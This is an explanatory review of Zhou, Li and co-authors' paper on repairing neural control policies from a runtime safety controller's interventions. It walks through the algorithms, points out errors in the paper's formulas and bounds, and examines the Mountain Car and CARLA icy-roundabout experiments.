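# Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair by Weichao Zhou, Wenchao Li and co-authors

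## What does a runtime safety controller do, and why repair the policy behind it?

*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* is a paper on neural networks that control machines such as cars and robots. In a common arrangement, a learned controller normally drives the system, and a separate safety controller overrides any action that would lead to danger. Weichao Zhou, Ruihan Gao, BaekGyu Kim, Eunsuk Kang and Wenchao Li propose to use those overrides as training data. They retrain the learned controller until overrides become rare, and try to change its behaviour as little as possible. They presented the work at the Runtime Verification conference in October 2020.

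Zhou and Li worked at Boston University, Gao at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, Kim at Toyota Motor North America and Kang at Carnegie Mellon University. Boston University's staff profile, *Wenchao Li*, lists Li as an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering and head of the Dependable Computing Laboratory. Li's research combines machine learning with formal methods, which specify and check mathematically what a system may do. Li previously earned a doctorate at Berkeley and worked at the research institute SRI International.

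### Policies and demonstrations

The systems in the paper move in discrete time steps. The *state* x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one step, such as a car's position, velocity and heading. The *action* u is what the controller sends to the machine, which for the car is an acceleration and a steering angle. The *dynamics* f give the next state from the current state and action, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A *policy* π, also called a controller, maps each state to an action, u = π(x). When the policy is a neural network, training changes its actions by adjusting its weights.

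*Imitation learning* adjusts the weights so that the policy reproduces a demonstrator's actions. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, engineers record the states an expert visits and the actions the expert takes there, then look for weights that make the policy disagree with the expert as rarely as possible. But a careful driver visits few dangerous states, and one who never skids out of the lane leaves no record of how to get back into it. Kleber makes this point about Li's later research in *Professor Wenchao Li Earns NSF CAREER Award*, explaining that safe demonstrations alone give a system no context for recognising an unsafe situation, and that demonstrating every hazard would be impractical.

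Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to earn a reward, can also produce an unsafe policy, because the reward may omit a safety requirement that somebody adds later. Zhou and colleagues tested repair on a driving policy trained by imitation and on a simpler policy trained by reinforcement learning. Their method works on the finished network, however it was trained.

### A guard beside the network

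Engineers who cannot verify a network for every state can run it alongside a trusted controller. This pattern, called the Simplex architecture, predates the current interest in neural control. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, described it as a way to introduce a new control program while the plant is running, and applied it to a vapour deposition system used to make semiconductors.

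*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. The monitor often relies on a region of attraction, the set of states from which the safe controller is certain to recover. Overestimating that region is dangerous, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) explains that underestimating it forces the monitor to switch early, which sacrifices the performance engineers wanted from the first controller.

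Zhou and colleagues use a safety controller that serves as both monitor and backup. Instead of computing such a region, it checks each action by planning forward from the current state with a model of the dynamics. They call this Model Predictive Safe Control. In reinforcement learning, such a controller is called a shield.

### One time step of the safety controller

The designer first chooses a function φ and defines a state x as safe if φ(x) ≤ 0 and unsafe otherwise. For lane keeping, φ can be the car's distance from the middle of the lane minus half the lane's width. Starting from a safe state, the system must not enter an unsafe one within the next T steps. At every time step, the controller does the following:

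1. It simulates the learned policy T steps ahead. If every state in the simulated run is safe, the policy's action goes to the machine and the check is over.
2. If the simulated run turns unsafe, a solver looks for any sequence of states and actions that satisfies three constraints:
   - the dynamics, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) for t = 0, …, T − 1;
   - safety, φ(xₜ) ≤ 0 for t = 1, …, T;
   - the first action, u₀ = π(x₀), which is the one the policy has just put out.

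If such a sequence exists, the policy's action still goes to the machine.
3. If none exists, the solver runs again without the constraint on the first action, and the controller applies the first action of the safe sequence the solver finds. This replacement is an *intervention*.

An unsafe simulated run therefore does not trigger an intervention by itself, because the policy's mistake may lie ten steps ahead while its present action does no harm. The controller lets a car accelerate towards a parked lorry as long as some manoeuvre within the look-ahead would still avoid the collision. Interventions come late under this rule, and many are probably abrupt.

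Both solver calls solve a feasibility problem. The objective is to minimise zero, so any sequence that satisfies the constraints is as good as any other. Zhou and colleagues point out that this is easier than ordinary model predictive control, in which the solver must find the sequence that best meets an objective. But nothing keeps the substitute close to the action it replaces. If the policy steers slightly too wide, a hard turn with full braking satisfies the constraints as well as a small correction would.

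*A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a 2026 tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, describes a predictive safety filter that differs on this point. The filter minimises ‖u₀ − u_des‖², the squared distance between the applied action and the desired one, so it passes a safe action unchanged and otherwise alters it as little as the constraints allow. The idea was already available in 2020, and Zhou and colleagues cite a 2018 filter by Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger that changes a learned controller's trajectories as little as possible. They chose to pursue closeness in the retraining and did not require the intervention to stay close to the desired action.

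A second difference affects the guarantee. The filter that Schoellig and colleagues describe requires the planned run to end in a terminal set, a region in which a known local controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The constraints above contain no such condition, so a safe plan at one step does not ensure that a safe plan exists at the next. Suppose that T is 20 steps of 0.03 s, or 0.6 s in total, and that a car travelling at 8 m/s can brake at 8 m/s². The car needs 4 m to stop, but it covers only about 3.4 m during 0.6 s of full braking. With a wall 3.7 m ahead, the 20-step check finds a run without a collision, although the collision is already certain. A designer therefore has to make T long enough for the hazards at hand.

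The search for a substitute action can also fail, which means that, according to the model, no available action prevents a violation within the look-ahead. Zhou and colleagues note that the controller still predicts the violation in advance, which leaves time for a more drastic response, such as a physical change to the system.

The paper's solver is a constrained version of the iterative linear quadratic regulator, which starts from the policy's simulated run, approximates the dynamics near that run with linear equations, computes small changes that lower a cost, and repeats from the improved run. It handles the safety constraint by adding a penalty to the cost instead of strictly enforcing it. The penalty is the sum over the look-ahead of exp(Mₜφ(xₜ)), with large constants Mₜ. If M is 50, a state with φ = −0.1 adds 0.007 to the cost and a state with φ = 0.1 adds about 148, so the changes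 that lead out of danger lower the cost most.

With a penalty, the solver always returns a run, even when it finds no safe one, but a run with a low penalty can still contain an unsafe state. Schoellig and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for soft constraints in general, which permit temporary violations to keep the optimisation solvable. The linear approximation holds only near the run from which the solver started, so a failed search does not prove that no safe action exists.

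### Why repair the policy: switching

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for not simply leaving the policy and the safety controller to work together. They illustrate the first with a car whose policy learned to steer round one corner and now has to take a slightly different one. Under this policy, the car drifts towards the edge of the lane. The safety controller brings it back and returns control to the policy, but the policy's weights haven't changed, so the car drifts again and weaves along the lane without leaving it.

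Jäger and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which small fluctuations near the boundary of the safe set can toggle a safety filter's constraints on and off, causing high-frequency chattering and wearing out actuators. Nesti and colleagues also warn that switching back and forth between two controllers can make a system unstable.

Some remedies leave the policy unchanged. Nesti and colleagues mention hysteresis, in which the threshold for returning control is stricter than the threshold for taking it, and blending, which mixes the two controllers' outputs. Blending produces smoother commands, but Jäger and colleagues consider it hard to certify, because a mixture of two sound controllers can settle where neither would alone, or their outputs can cancel out. Both remedies also address only the handover between controllers. A policy that outputs a bad action at a certain bend will do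 so again on the next lap unless the policy itself is changed.

### Why repair the policy: computing time

The other reason to repair the policy is to save computing time. Let n be the time the network takes to compute one action, and let s₁ and s₂ be the solver's times with and without the constraint on the first action. A step takes at least T × n when the simulated run is safe. It takes T × n + s₁ when the solver has to confirm that the policy's action is safe, and T × n + s₁ + s₂ when it has to find a substitute.

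On a desktop with an Intel Core i7-8700 processor, Zhou and colleagues measured average run times of 0.0003 s for the network and 0.39 s for the solver. Their simulated car takes a new action every 0.03 s. They report only one solver time, so the table below uses it for both calls. They do not state the look-ahead T used in their experiments, so the table assumes 20 steps for illustration.

| Outcome of the check | Computation | Time | Control intervals |
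|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated run is safe | 20 network evaluations | 0.006 s | 0.2 |
| Solver clears the policy's action | the same, plus one solver call | 0.396 s | 13.2 |
| Solver finds a substitute | the same, plus two solver calls | 0.786 s | 26.2 |

One solver call takes as long as 13 control intervals, or 1,300 evaluations of the network. At 8 m/s, the target speed in the driving experiment, a real car would travel about 3 m during that call, whereas a simulator can pause while the solver runs.

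Long look-aheads take a lot of computation even without the solver. At T = 100, the forward simulation alone takes the whole 0.03 s time step. In the driving experiment, the car has five seconds to return to its lane under the safety requirement, and looking ahead that far would take about 167 steps.

Repair lowers the average computation time per step, because a policy whose simulated runs are nearly always safe rarely triggers the solver. But each solver call still takes as long as it did before the repair, so the worst-case time is unchanged, and a designer who must meet a deadline at every step still has to allow for it.

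How much this reason matters depends on the system. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), solver times for predictive control of a robot arm rise from 5.7 to 39 milliseconds as the look-ahead grows from 5 to 60 steps, while a learned policy with its own safety check takes less than 0.7 milliseconds. Jäger and colleagues moved most of the analysis to design time, which cut the time for their switching decision to 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. Computation can still be very slow when the model of the dynamics is a neural network. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) reports times from about 0.04 s on a pendulum to more than ten seconds on harder tasks. The tasks and computers differ too much to rank these methods. But the 0.39 s figure comes from one solver on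 one problem, and for an engineer with a much faster check, the weaving car would be the better argument for repair.

### What repair assumes

Repairing a policy requires being able to read and change the network's weights and to differentiate its output. Retraining uses derivatives with respect to the weights. The more careful of the paper's two algorithms also needs derivatives with respect to the state, to predict how the policy's action changes when a trajectory shifts. A company that rents a driving policy through an interface that returns only actions could add a safety controller but could not repair the policy this way.

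The method also needs a safety function φ and a model of the dynamics. The model can be approximate, like the simple bicycle model that replaces the simulator's unknown physics in the driving experiment. But the controller uses the model to check whether a safe continuation exists, so an error in the model can make it allow a dangerous action or replace a harmless one. Because the interventions become training data, the error can also end up in the policy.

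Zhou and colleagues do not assume access to the original training data or to a cost function that scores how well the policy does its task. Their method therefore suits a deployed network whose makers kept no data, or a policy trained on human driving, where nobody wrote the goal as a formula. They say the missing cost function distinguishes their work from an earlier method that also trained networks on a predictive controller's output. Without a cost function, they cannot measure performance directly during the repair, so the original policy's behaviour is their only guide to good driving.

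## How does the repair work?

Repair aims to make interventions by the safety controller rare. Zhou and colleagues define this goal in Definition 2, but the formula has a mistake in both the conference paper and the extended version. It minimises how often the controller leaves the policy's action unchanged, which would make interventions as common as possible. The researchers explain right after the formula that they want the opposite, so the equals sign should presumably be a not-equal sign.

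A policy that rarely needs intervention can still be a bad one, for example if it keeps a car parked. Zhou and colleagues therefore offer two methods. Naive repair changes the policy only to make it safer, while minimally deviating repair also tries to preserve the original policy's behavior.

### Naive repair

Naive repair (Algorithm 1) is a loop:

1. Run the learned controller and the safety controller together and record a batch of trajectories.
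2. If the safety controller never intervened in the batch, stop and return the policy and the batch.
3. Otherwise, add every state and the action applied there to the data from earlier rounds, retrain the policy on all of it, and return to step 1.

If interventions still occur after the maximum number of rounds, the algorithm returns the latest policy with an empty batch to mark the failure. Zhou and colleagues have high confidence that a policy is safe if it produces a batch of trajectories without interventions, and their confidence increases with the number of trajectories.

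The training data include the steps without an intervention, where the recorded action is the policy's own. These steps discourage changes to the policy's behavior where it is already safe. They also far outnumber the corrections. In a run of 400 steps with 10 interventions, 390 of the examples repeat what the policy already does, which may be one reason the loop needs several rounds. From the second round on, the policy's own actions come from a retrained network, so the new data also preserve any drift from the original policy.

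The loop resembles DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In DAgger, the current policy runs, an expert supplies the right action for every state the policy visits, and the policy retrains on all the data collected so far. This gives the policy examples of recovering from mistakes, which careful demonstrations lack.

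Naive repair learns from the safety controller, which is a worse teacher than the expert in DAgger. DAgger's expert is good at the task, and Ross and colleagues prove guarantees about the trained policy's performance relative to that expert. The safety controller does not correct a policy that drives safely but badly, and a policy that copied the controller perfectly would turn and brake harder than necessary.

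### How much can interventions cost?

Theorem 1 in the paper bounds the performance lost when the safety controller works alongside the original policy. Each state has a cost between 0 and 1, and the cost of a run is the sum over its H steps. The theorem assumes that the original policy is optimal for this cost. Let ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ be the chances that a run contains at least one, two and three interventions. Then:

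extra cost ≤ ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

The proof uses the *advantage* of an action, which is the extra expected cost of taking that action once and following the original policy afterwards. The extra cost of a whole run equals the expected sum of these advantages. The original policy's own actions contribute nothing to this sum, so only interventions count, and an intervention at step t can add at most H − t. The proof assigns H to the first intervention and H − 1 to the last. For those in between, it adds H − t for every step from 1 to H − 1, weighted by ε₃, which counts the same later states many times.

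A shorter argument, which is not in the paper, gives a tighter bound. If the safety controller never intervenes in a run, the system behaves as it would under the original policy, at the same cost. If it intervenes at least once, the run can cost at most H more, however many interventions follow. The extra cost is therefore at most ε₁H, which is the theorem's first term alone, and the original policy need not be optimal. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove more generally, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that the gap in total reward between two policies is at most the largest possible total reward times the chance that their actions differ at least once in a run.

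Suppose a run has 400 steps and the three chances are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. The theorem's bound on the extra cost is then about 40 + 20 + 1,596 = 1,656. The direct bound is 40, and the extra cost of a run can't exceed 400.

The extra cost cannot exceed H. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it can grow quadratically with H as multiple interventions become more likely, but an upper bound does not show that such a cost ever occurs. Quadratic growth makes sense only in terms of p, the average chance of an intervention per step. The chance of at least one intervention in a run is at most pH, so the extra cost is at most pH². If p is 1 in 4,000, this bound is 40 for 400 steps and 160 for 800 steps. Once pH reaches 1, the bound is H.

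Ross and colleagues cite a bound of this quadratic form for imitation learning, and some tasks reach it. They also prove a smaller bound for tasks in which the expert can recover from a wrong action at limited cost. The same reasoning applies to interventions. If each one adds at most k to the total cost, the extra cost is at most k times the expected number of interventions. For example, a swerve from which the policy recovers within ten steps adds at most about 10, even in a very long run.

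None of these bounds is very informative about the retrained network. Its actions differ slightly from the original's at almost every step, so the chance of at least one difference is close to 1. Small differences can also build up as each one shifts the next state. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes a result by Simchowitz and colleagues that changing the learning procedure cannot rule out exponential growth of such errors when actions are continuous. A common remedy is to gather new data from the policy's own runs, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still calls DAgger a standard method for doing this.

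Theorem 1 weakly supports the paper's second method. The better reason for that method is that naive repair copies whichever safe action the solver happens to find.

### Staying close to the original policy

In a simple example, a system's next position is its current position plus the action, and positions up to 1 are safe. The system starts at 0.8, where the original policy's action is 0.5. That would lead to 1.3, so the safety controller intervenes. Any action up to 0.2 is safe, and the solver may return −0.3, which naive repair then trains the policy to output. The safe action closest to the original is 0.2, with half the squared deviation equal to 0.045, compared with 0.32 for −0.3.

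Definition 3 describes minimally deviating repair as finding weights that minimise the expected difference between the new and the original policy's actions, over the states that the new policy visits. The safety controller must also accept the new policy's action in every state. No policy can meet that condition literally if there are states where no action can keep the system safe, but Zhou and colleagues interpret it as safety at every step of the policy's own trajectories.

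The definition compares actions because similar weights do not guarantee similar behaviour. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023), which repairs controllers for a lower-leg prosthesis, notes that a subtle change in the weights can change a network's performance considerably.

Zhou and colleagues derive their measure of deviation from probability. They imagine that the original policy π₀ adds random Gaussian noise to its actions, and ask how likely it would then be to produce the new policy's trajectories. The most likely trajectories are those that minimise

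J = Σ ½‖π(xₜ) − π₀(xₜ)‖²,

where π is the new policy and the sum runs over all steps of all trajectories in the batch. The noise has the same size in every component of the action, so units matter. If steering is in radians, a change of 0.1, or about six degrees, counts as much as a barely noticeable 0.1 m/s² of acceleration. A designer would probably want to rescale the actions first.

### From weights to trajectories

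Minimising J under a safety constraint is awkward because J depends on the weights θ, whereas the constraint concerns the states. Zhou and colleagues connect them with a linear approximation. If the weights change by a small amount δθ, each trajectory shifts a little, and the changes in state and action satisfy

δuₜ ≈ Aₜδxₜ + Bₜδθ,

where Aₜ and Bₜ are the derivatives of the policy's action with respect to the state and the weights. The first term is the change that the old weights would produce anyway because the system is in a different state. The second is what the new weights have to add. Suppose that a plan moves a car half a metre to the side and changes its steering by −0.15. If the old weights would already change the steering by −0.1 at the new position, the new weights must supply the other −0.05.

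The method can therefore optimise the trajectories first and work out the weights afterwards. Starting from a clean batch, a solver chooses the changes δxₜ and δuₜ that reduce J the most, subject to two constraints:

- the shifted trajectory must follow the linearised dynamics, δxₜ₊₁ = (∂f/∂x)δxₜ + (∂f/∂u)δuₜ;
- every shifted state must be safe, φ(xₜ + δxₜ) ≤ 0.

The batch has to be clean because leaving every trajectory unchanged then satisfies both constraints, so a solution always exists.

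In the example, let the policy be u = θx with a single weight θ. The original weight is 0.625, which gives the action 0.5 at position 0.8. After naive repair, the weight is −0.375 and the action is −0.3. Returning to the original action would require an increase of 0.8, but the next position is now 0.5 and may rise by only 0.5. The solver therefore raises the action by 0.5, to 0.2. The weight change δθ satisfies 0.8 × δθ = 0.5, so δθ is 0.625 and the new weight is 0.25.

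Realistic problems can be much harder to solve. If the safety constraint is convex, meaning that any point between two safe points is also safe, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Otherwise it can be NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Avoiding a parked car is not a convex constraint, because a car can safely pass on the left or right but not halfway between. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly solved a shorter problem covering only the next few steps, rather than solving for a whole run at once.

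### From trajectories back to weights

The new weights come from either solving the linear equations Bₜδθ = δuₜ − Aₜδxₜ for all steps together or retraining the network on the shifted states and actions.

Either way, a single set of weights may not be able to reproduce all the optimised trajectories, because the solver chose each one separately. Suppose the batch in the example also contains a one-step run from position 0.4. The original action there is 0.25, which is safe, so the solver restores it. That requires a weight of 0.625, whereas the run from 0.8 requires 0.25. The least-squares compromise is 0.325. At position 0.8, this weight gives the action 0.26, which leads to the unsafe position 1.06 even though both optimised runs were safe.

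A large network is far more flexible than a policy with one weight, but it still tends to give similar actions in similar states. If two runs approach a parked car on paths a centimetre apart and the solver steers one left and the other right, a network that averages the two actions will steer into the car.

Montgomery and Levine (2016) discuss the same problem in *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent*, for a family of methods that optimise separate local controllers and then train one network to imitate them. They warn that a single network may not be able to reproduce all the controllers, and say that most of these methods include a mechanism that forces the controllers and the network to agree. Their version limits how far each controller may move from the network's current behaviour in one round. Zhou and colleagues include no such limit in their trajectory problem, but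 they note that its solution is only a lower bound on their original objective, so the solver may find a closer match than any one network can achieve.

They deal with the resulting errors by running naive repair again after every update. The full procedure (Algorithm 2) is:

1. Apply naive repair to the original policy. If it produces no clean batch, report failure.
2. Optimise the trajectories in the clean batch.
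3. Compute new weights from the optimised trajectories.
4. Apply naive repair to the updated policy. If it produces no clean batch, return the policy from the previous round.
5. If J has changed by no more than a small threshold since the previous round, return the new policy. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to a maximum number of rounds.

Step 4 can undo part of the progress, because any new intervention may again be far from the original action. The stopping rule also does not depend on whether J rose or fell, so the loop continues even after a sharp rise, and the policy it finally returns may not be the closest one it found. DAgger returns the policy that performs best in validation, and a similar rule would be easy to add here.

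### An error in the quadratic term

Anyone who reimplements the method should check the formula that approximates J in the trajectory problem. Let r be the current deviation from the original action at one step, and let w = δu − Aδx be the part of the action change that the new weights must supply. After the change, half the squared deviation is

½‖r + w‖² = ½‖r‖² + r·w + ½‖w‖².

The last term is the one the Gauss-Newton method would use. This method approximates the curvature of a sum of squares using only the network's first derivatives, and the approximation is good when the deviations are small (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019, *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*).

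Zhou and colleagues call their step Gauss-Newton, but their formula has ½(r·w)² in place of ½‖w‖². The formula multiplies the gradient of the loss by itself, which gives a different matrix from the Gauss-Newton matrix. Martens (2014) notes in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that people often confuse the two.

With a single action, the correct term gives the step w = −r, which restores the original action exactly if the safety constraint allows it. The printed term gives w = −1/r. In the example, r is −0.8 after naive repair, so the step would be 1.25 instead of 0.8 and would overshoot the original action, although here the safety constraint stops both at 0.5. If r were −0.1, the step would be 10 instead of 0.1. Kunstner and colleagues describe the same problem in general terms. The matrix shrinks to zero along with the deviations, and far from an optimum the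 steps grow almost in inverse proportion to the gradient.

Where the policy already matches the original, r is zero, so the printed objective does not penalize changes to the action. The solver can then alter the behaviour that the method should preserve. Similarly, if only the steering deviates, the objective does not penalize changes to the acceleration.

The printed matrix also has two smaller errors. Its quadratic part is half as large as the preceding derivation implies, and the term that combines state and action changes lacks a minus sign. The code behind the experiments may have been correct, in which case all of these errors exist only in print. Using ½‖δu − Aδx‖² as the quadratic term fixes them all. The true Gauss-Newton matrix also has practical support, since *Error whitening* (2026) reports that it has repeatedly outperformed even Newton's method, which uses the exact second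 derivatives. Retraining the network instead of solving the linear equations does not avoid the errors, because both methods start from the trajectories that this formula produces.

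## What did the two experiments show?

Zhou and colleagues tested both repair algorithms in simulation, on a toy problem called Mountain Car and on a car that skids on ice. In each experiment, the original policy did its task well but broke a safety rule. The researchers checked whether the repaired policies obeyed the rule and how much performance they lost.

### Mountain Car

A car starts in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The state consists of the position p and velocity v, and the action u is a force between −1 and 1. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, the documentation for the task, gives the dynamics:

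vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + 0.0015uₜ − 0.0025 cos(3pₜ)

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + vₜ₊₁

Each run starts at rest, at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4, and ends when the car reaches p = 0.45.

Zhou and colleagues trained a neural network on this task with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The trained policy reaches the top in an average of 83.8 steps over 1,000 runs. They then added a rule that the car's velocity must not exceed 0.02 at the top. The policy breaks this rule in every run they plot.

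Zhou, Li and their co-authors repaired the policy with 20 trajectories per iteration. Naive repair produces a policy that takes 89.3 steps on average, 5.5 more than the original. Minimally deviating repair cuts the average to 84.9, removing 80% of the added steps. The resulting policy obeys the rule in all runs without interventions.

A policy can obey this rule and still keep most of its original run by braking at the end. Close to the top, gravity and full reverse force together reduce the velocity by 0.002 to 0.003 per step, so a car that is 0.02 too fast can lose the excess in about seven to ten steps. A naively repaired policy probably brakes earlier or harder than that.

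The task is also easy in that the safety controller can use the exact dynamics and the runs differ only in their starting position. The paper does not report how many steps the original policy needs when the safety controller works alongside it, so the experiment can't show whether a repaired policy is faster than that combination. The paper also doesn't give the spread of the results or the number of runs behind the two repaired averages. If the step counts had a standard deviation of 5 and each average came from 20 runs, the standard error would be about 1.1 steps. That is as large as the remaining gap to the original policy, though much smaller than the 4.4-step difference between the two repairs.

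An average can also improve even if a repair makes results worse from some starting states. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) applies a different repair method to another Mountain Car controller and counts results separately for 900 regions of starting states. The method fixed 123 of the 523 failing regions and broke none of the 366 successful ones. A search without the method's safeguard fixed 189 failing regions but broke 29 successful ones.

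### A patch of ice in a roundabout

The driving experiment uses CARLA, an open-source simulator for autonomous driving research that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced in *CARLA* (2017). Zhou and colleagues manually drove a simulated car at 8 m/s in the middle of the lane on several empty roads, then trained a neural network to imitate this driving. The state includes the car's position, velocity and heading.

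"Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair" then puts the car in a roundabout with no other traffic, where the policy drives well. The paper then adds a patch with zero friction, which the policy had not encountered in training. The car skids across the outer lane boundary, and the policy keeps driving outside the lane. The safety rule requires the car to return to its lane within five seconds of leaving it.

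The safety controller's approximate bicycle model comes from Chen, Zhan and Tomizuka's *Constrained Iterative LQR for On-Road Autonomous Driving Motion Planning*. The model has no friction term, and the car always moves in the direction it is facing. The heading θ changes at the rate (v/L) tan δ, where v is the speed, L the distance between the axles and δ the steering angle.

Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018), in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, consider a bicycle model of this kind valid as long as the sideways acceleration stays below 0.5μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. For a car at 8 m/s on a dry road with μ = 1, the model is valid on curves with a radius above about 13 m. On the ice μ is zero, so the model is invalid on every curve.

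Zhou and colleagues conclude that repair works even with an approximate model. But the experiment is a weak test, because neither steering nor braking affects a car on frictionless ice. The policy can influence only how the car enters the icy patch and what it does after leaving it. By then the tyres grip again, and the model is roughly right once the car has stopped sliding sideways. A road with half the usual grip would be a harder test, because steering would still work but less well than the model predicts.

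The low speed also helps. In *Mismatch-Aware Adaptive Constraint Tightening for Bicycle-Model Trajectory Optimization*, Lyu and Liu (2026) simulated a car with normal grip taking a gentle bend at 15 m/s. It drifted 1.04 m outward from its bicycle-model plan within 1.5 seconds. Their analysis predicts that below 12 m/s the same car initially turns more sharply than planned, which keeps it away from the outer boundary.

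### How the policies drove

Zhou and colleagues collected 10 trajectories per iteration. Naive repair needed 5 iterations to produce a policy that no longer triggered the safety controller. Minimally deviating repair started from that policy and ran for another 25 iterations. The table gives the results, with 0.03 s per step. The lowest speed excludes the period before the car first reaches 8 m/s.

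| Condition | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from mid-lane (m) | Total steps | Variance of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no ice | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 | 396 | 0.53 |
| Original policy, ice | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 | 0.79 |
| Original policy with safety controller, ice | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 | 2.1 |
| Naive repair, ice | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 | 2.4 |
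| Minimally deviating repair, ice | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 | 0.73 |

On the ice, the original policy drives at the same average speed as on the dry road but needs 24 more steps. Multiplying speed by time gives a distance of about 101 m instead of 95 m, which makes sense for a car that circles outside its lane.

The safety controller brings the car back but slows it almost to a standstill, to as little as 1.2 m/s. This is consistent with a solver that accepts any safe action. The car now takes 58 steps, or 1.7 seconds, longer on ice than on the dry road.

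Naive repair hardly improves on the unrepaired policy paired with the safety controller. It saves 14 steps and brakes less severely, but its speed varies more and the car is farther from mid-lane, at 1.1 m instead of 0.81 m. The unrepaired pair is therefore the better choice if lane keeping matters most. The main benefit of naive repair here is that the slow solver runs less often.

Minimally deviating repair does much better. The ice delays it by only 17 steps, and its lowest speed is the same as the original policy's. It beats naive repair on all eight of the paper's measures and the unrepaired pair on six. It ties with the pair on the other two, which describe how smoothly the distance from mid-lane changes. Both have a variance of 1.0 in that distance and a standard deviation of 0.033 m in its change from step to step.

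### How did the controller check the five-second rule?

Zhou and colleagues count a state as unsafe if the car is more than half a lane width from the center of the lane, and they require every state within the look-ahead to be safe. Taken literally, this means the car may not leave the lane at all, but the rule allows it five seconds to return. The paper does not explain how they turned the rule into a constraint on individual states.

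The results suggest that the researchers did not use the literal check. After minimally deviating repair, the car's distance from mid-lane has a mean of 0.63 m and a variance of 1.0 m², so the mean squared distance is 1.0 + 0.63² ≈ 1.4 m². The mean squared distance can't exceed the mean distance times the largest distance, so the largest distance must be at least 1.4/0.63 ≈ 2.2 m. If the lane is 3.5 m wide, a common width, the car was outside it at that point and the literal check would have led to an intervention, but the researchers report none.

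Zhou, Li and their co-authors may have applied the constraint only to states more than five seconds after a crossing, or they may have added a clock to the state. Anyone repeating the experiment needs to know which, because the choice determines what counts as an intervention.

The run also ends soon after the deadline. The cars lose speed on the ice at around step 220, and the original policy finishes at step 420, six seconds later, so it breaks the rule by only about a second.

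### Removing the ice

Zhou and colleagues then removed the ice and ran both repaired policies in the original roundabout. The naively repaired policy steered towards the centre and briefly crossed the inner lane boundary before returning to the lane. The policy from minimally deviating repair stayed close to the middle of the lane. The paper shows these results only as plotted paths, without measurements.

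Naive repair created a fault on a dry road where the original policy drove well. The safety rule would probably not detect it, because the car returns to its lane quickly.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the naively repaired policy may have overfitted, learning to steer inward in the states where the car used to lose traction. The policy cannot detect the ice in advance because the state does not include friction. But the state does include the car's position, and the ice is always in the same place, so the network can reproduce the safety controller's corrections by steering inward whenever the car reaches that place, whether or not it is skidding. The paper does not specify whether position means a point on the map or an offset from the lane, but even with an offset, the policy could infer the location from the heading, because a car driving round a circle has a different heading at each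 point.

Training with the ice present does little to discourage the network from steering inward, because doing so has no effect while the car is on the ice. On a dry road, the same action turns the car towards the centre. Minimally deviating repair counteracts this tendency by pulling the actions back towards those of the original policy.

Other driving models also rely on location cues. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) found in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* that nearly all the leading models in CARLA recover from sideways errors because they have a strong tendency to steer towards target points along the route.

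Good driving on the dry road does not show that the policy from minimally deviating repair can recover from skids elsewhere. It may have learned corrections only for positions just outside the lane near the icy patch, and it never reaches those positions on a dry road. Moving the ice a quarter of the way round the roundabout would have tested this directly.

### What the experiments leave untested

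The driving results come from one roundabout with one patch of ice. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) tested an imitation-trained policy on routes and in a town that were not used in training. Kieto saw the car recover from large deviations but does not claim that it does so systematically, because showing that would take controlled tests. The same caution applies to the repaired policies, which the researchers tested only in the roundabout where they repaired them.

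Traffic could change the results considerably. A car that slows to 1.2 m/s in a roundabout might be hit from behind, and a quick return to the lane is dangerous if another car is already there. The safety function would also have to cover collisions with other cars, which would make the trajectory problem harder to solve.

As with Mountain Car, Zhou and colleagues report no measure of spread across repeated runs for the driving results. The start and finish lines are fixed, and they do not say what differs between the 10 trajectories in a batch. If the car always starts in the same state, the trajectories may be almost identical. They also do not report repeating the repair from the beginning, although retraining a network with different random settings can produce a different policy. The difference between lowest speeds of 2.4 and 5.2 m/s is probably too large to be due to chance, but the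 difference between 413 and 420 steps could be.

The researchers compare their two algorithms with each other, the original policy and the unrepaired pair, but not with any other training method. Minimally deviating repair used far more data, at least 250 trajectories over its 25 iterations, while naive repair used about 50. A simple alternative would have been to run naive repair with a safety controller that picks the safe action closest to the policy's own. If the resulting policy had driven equally well, the trajectory optimisation would have been unnecessary for this task.

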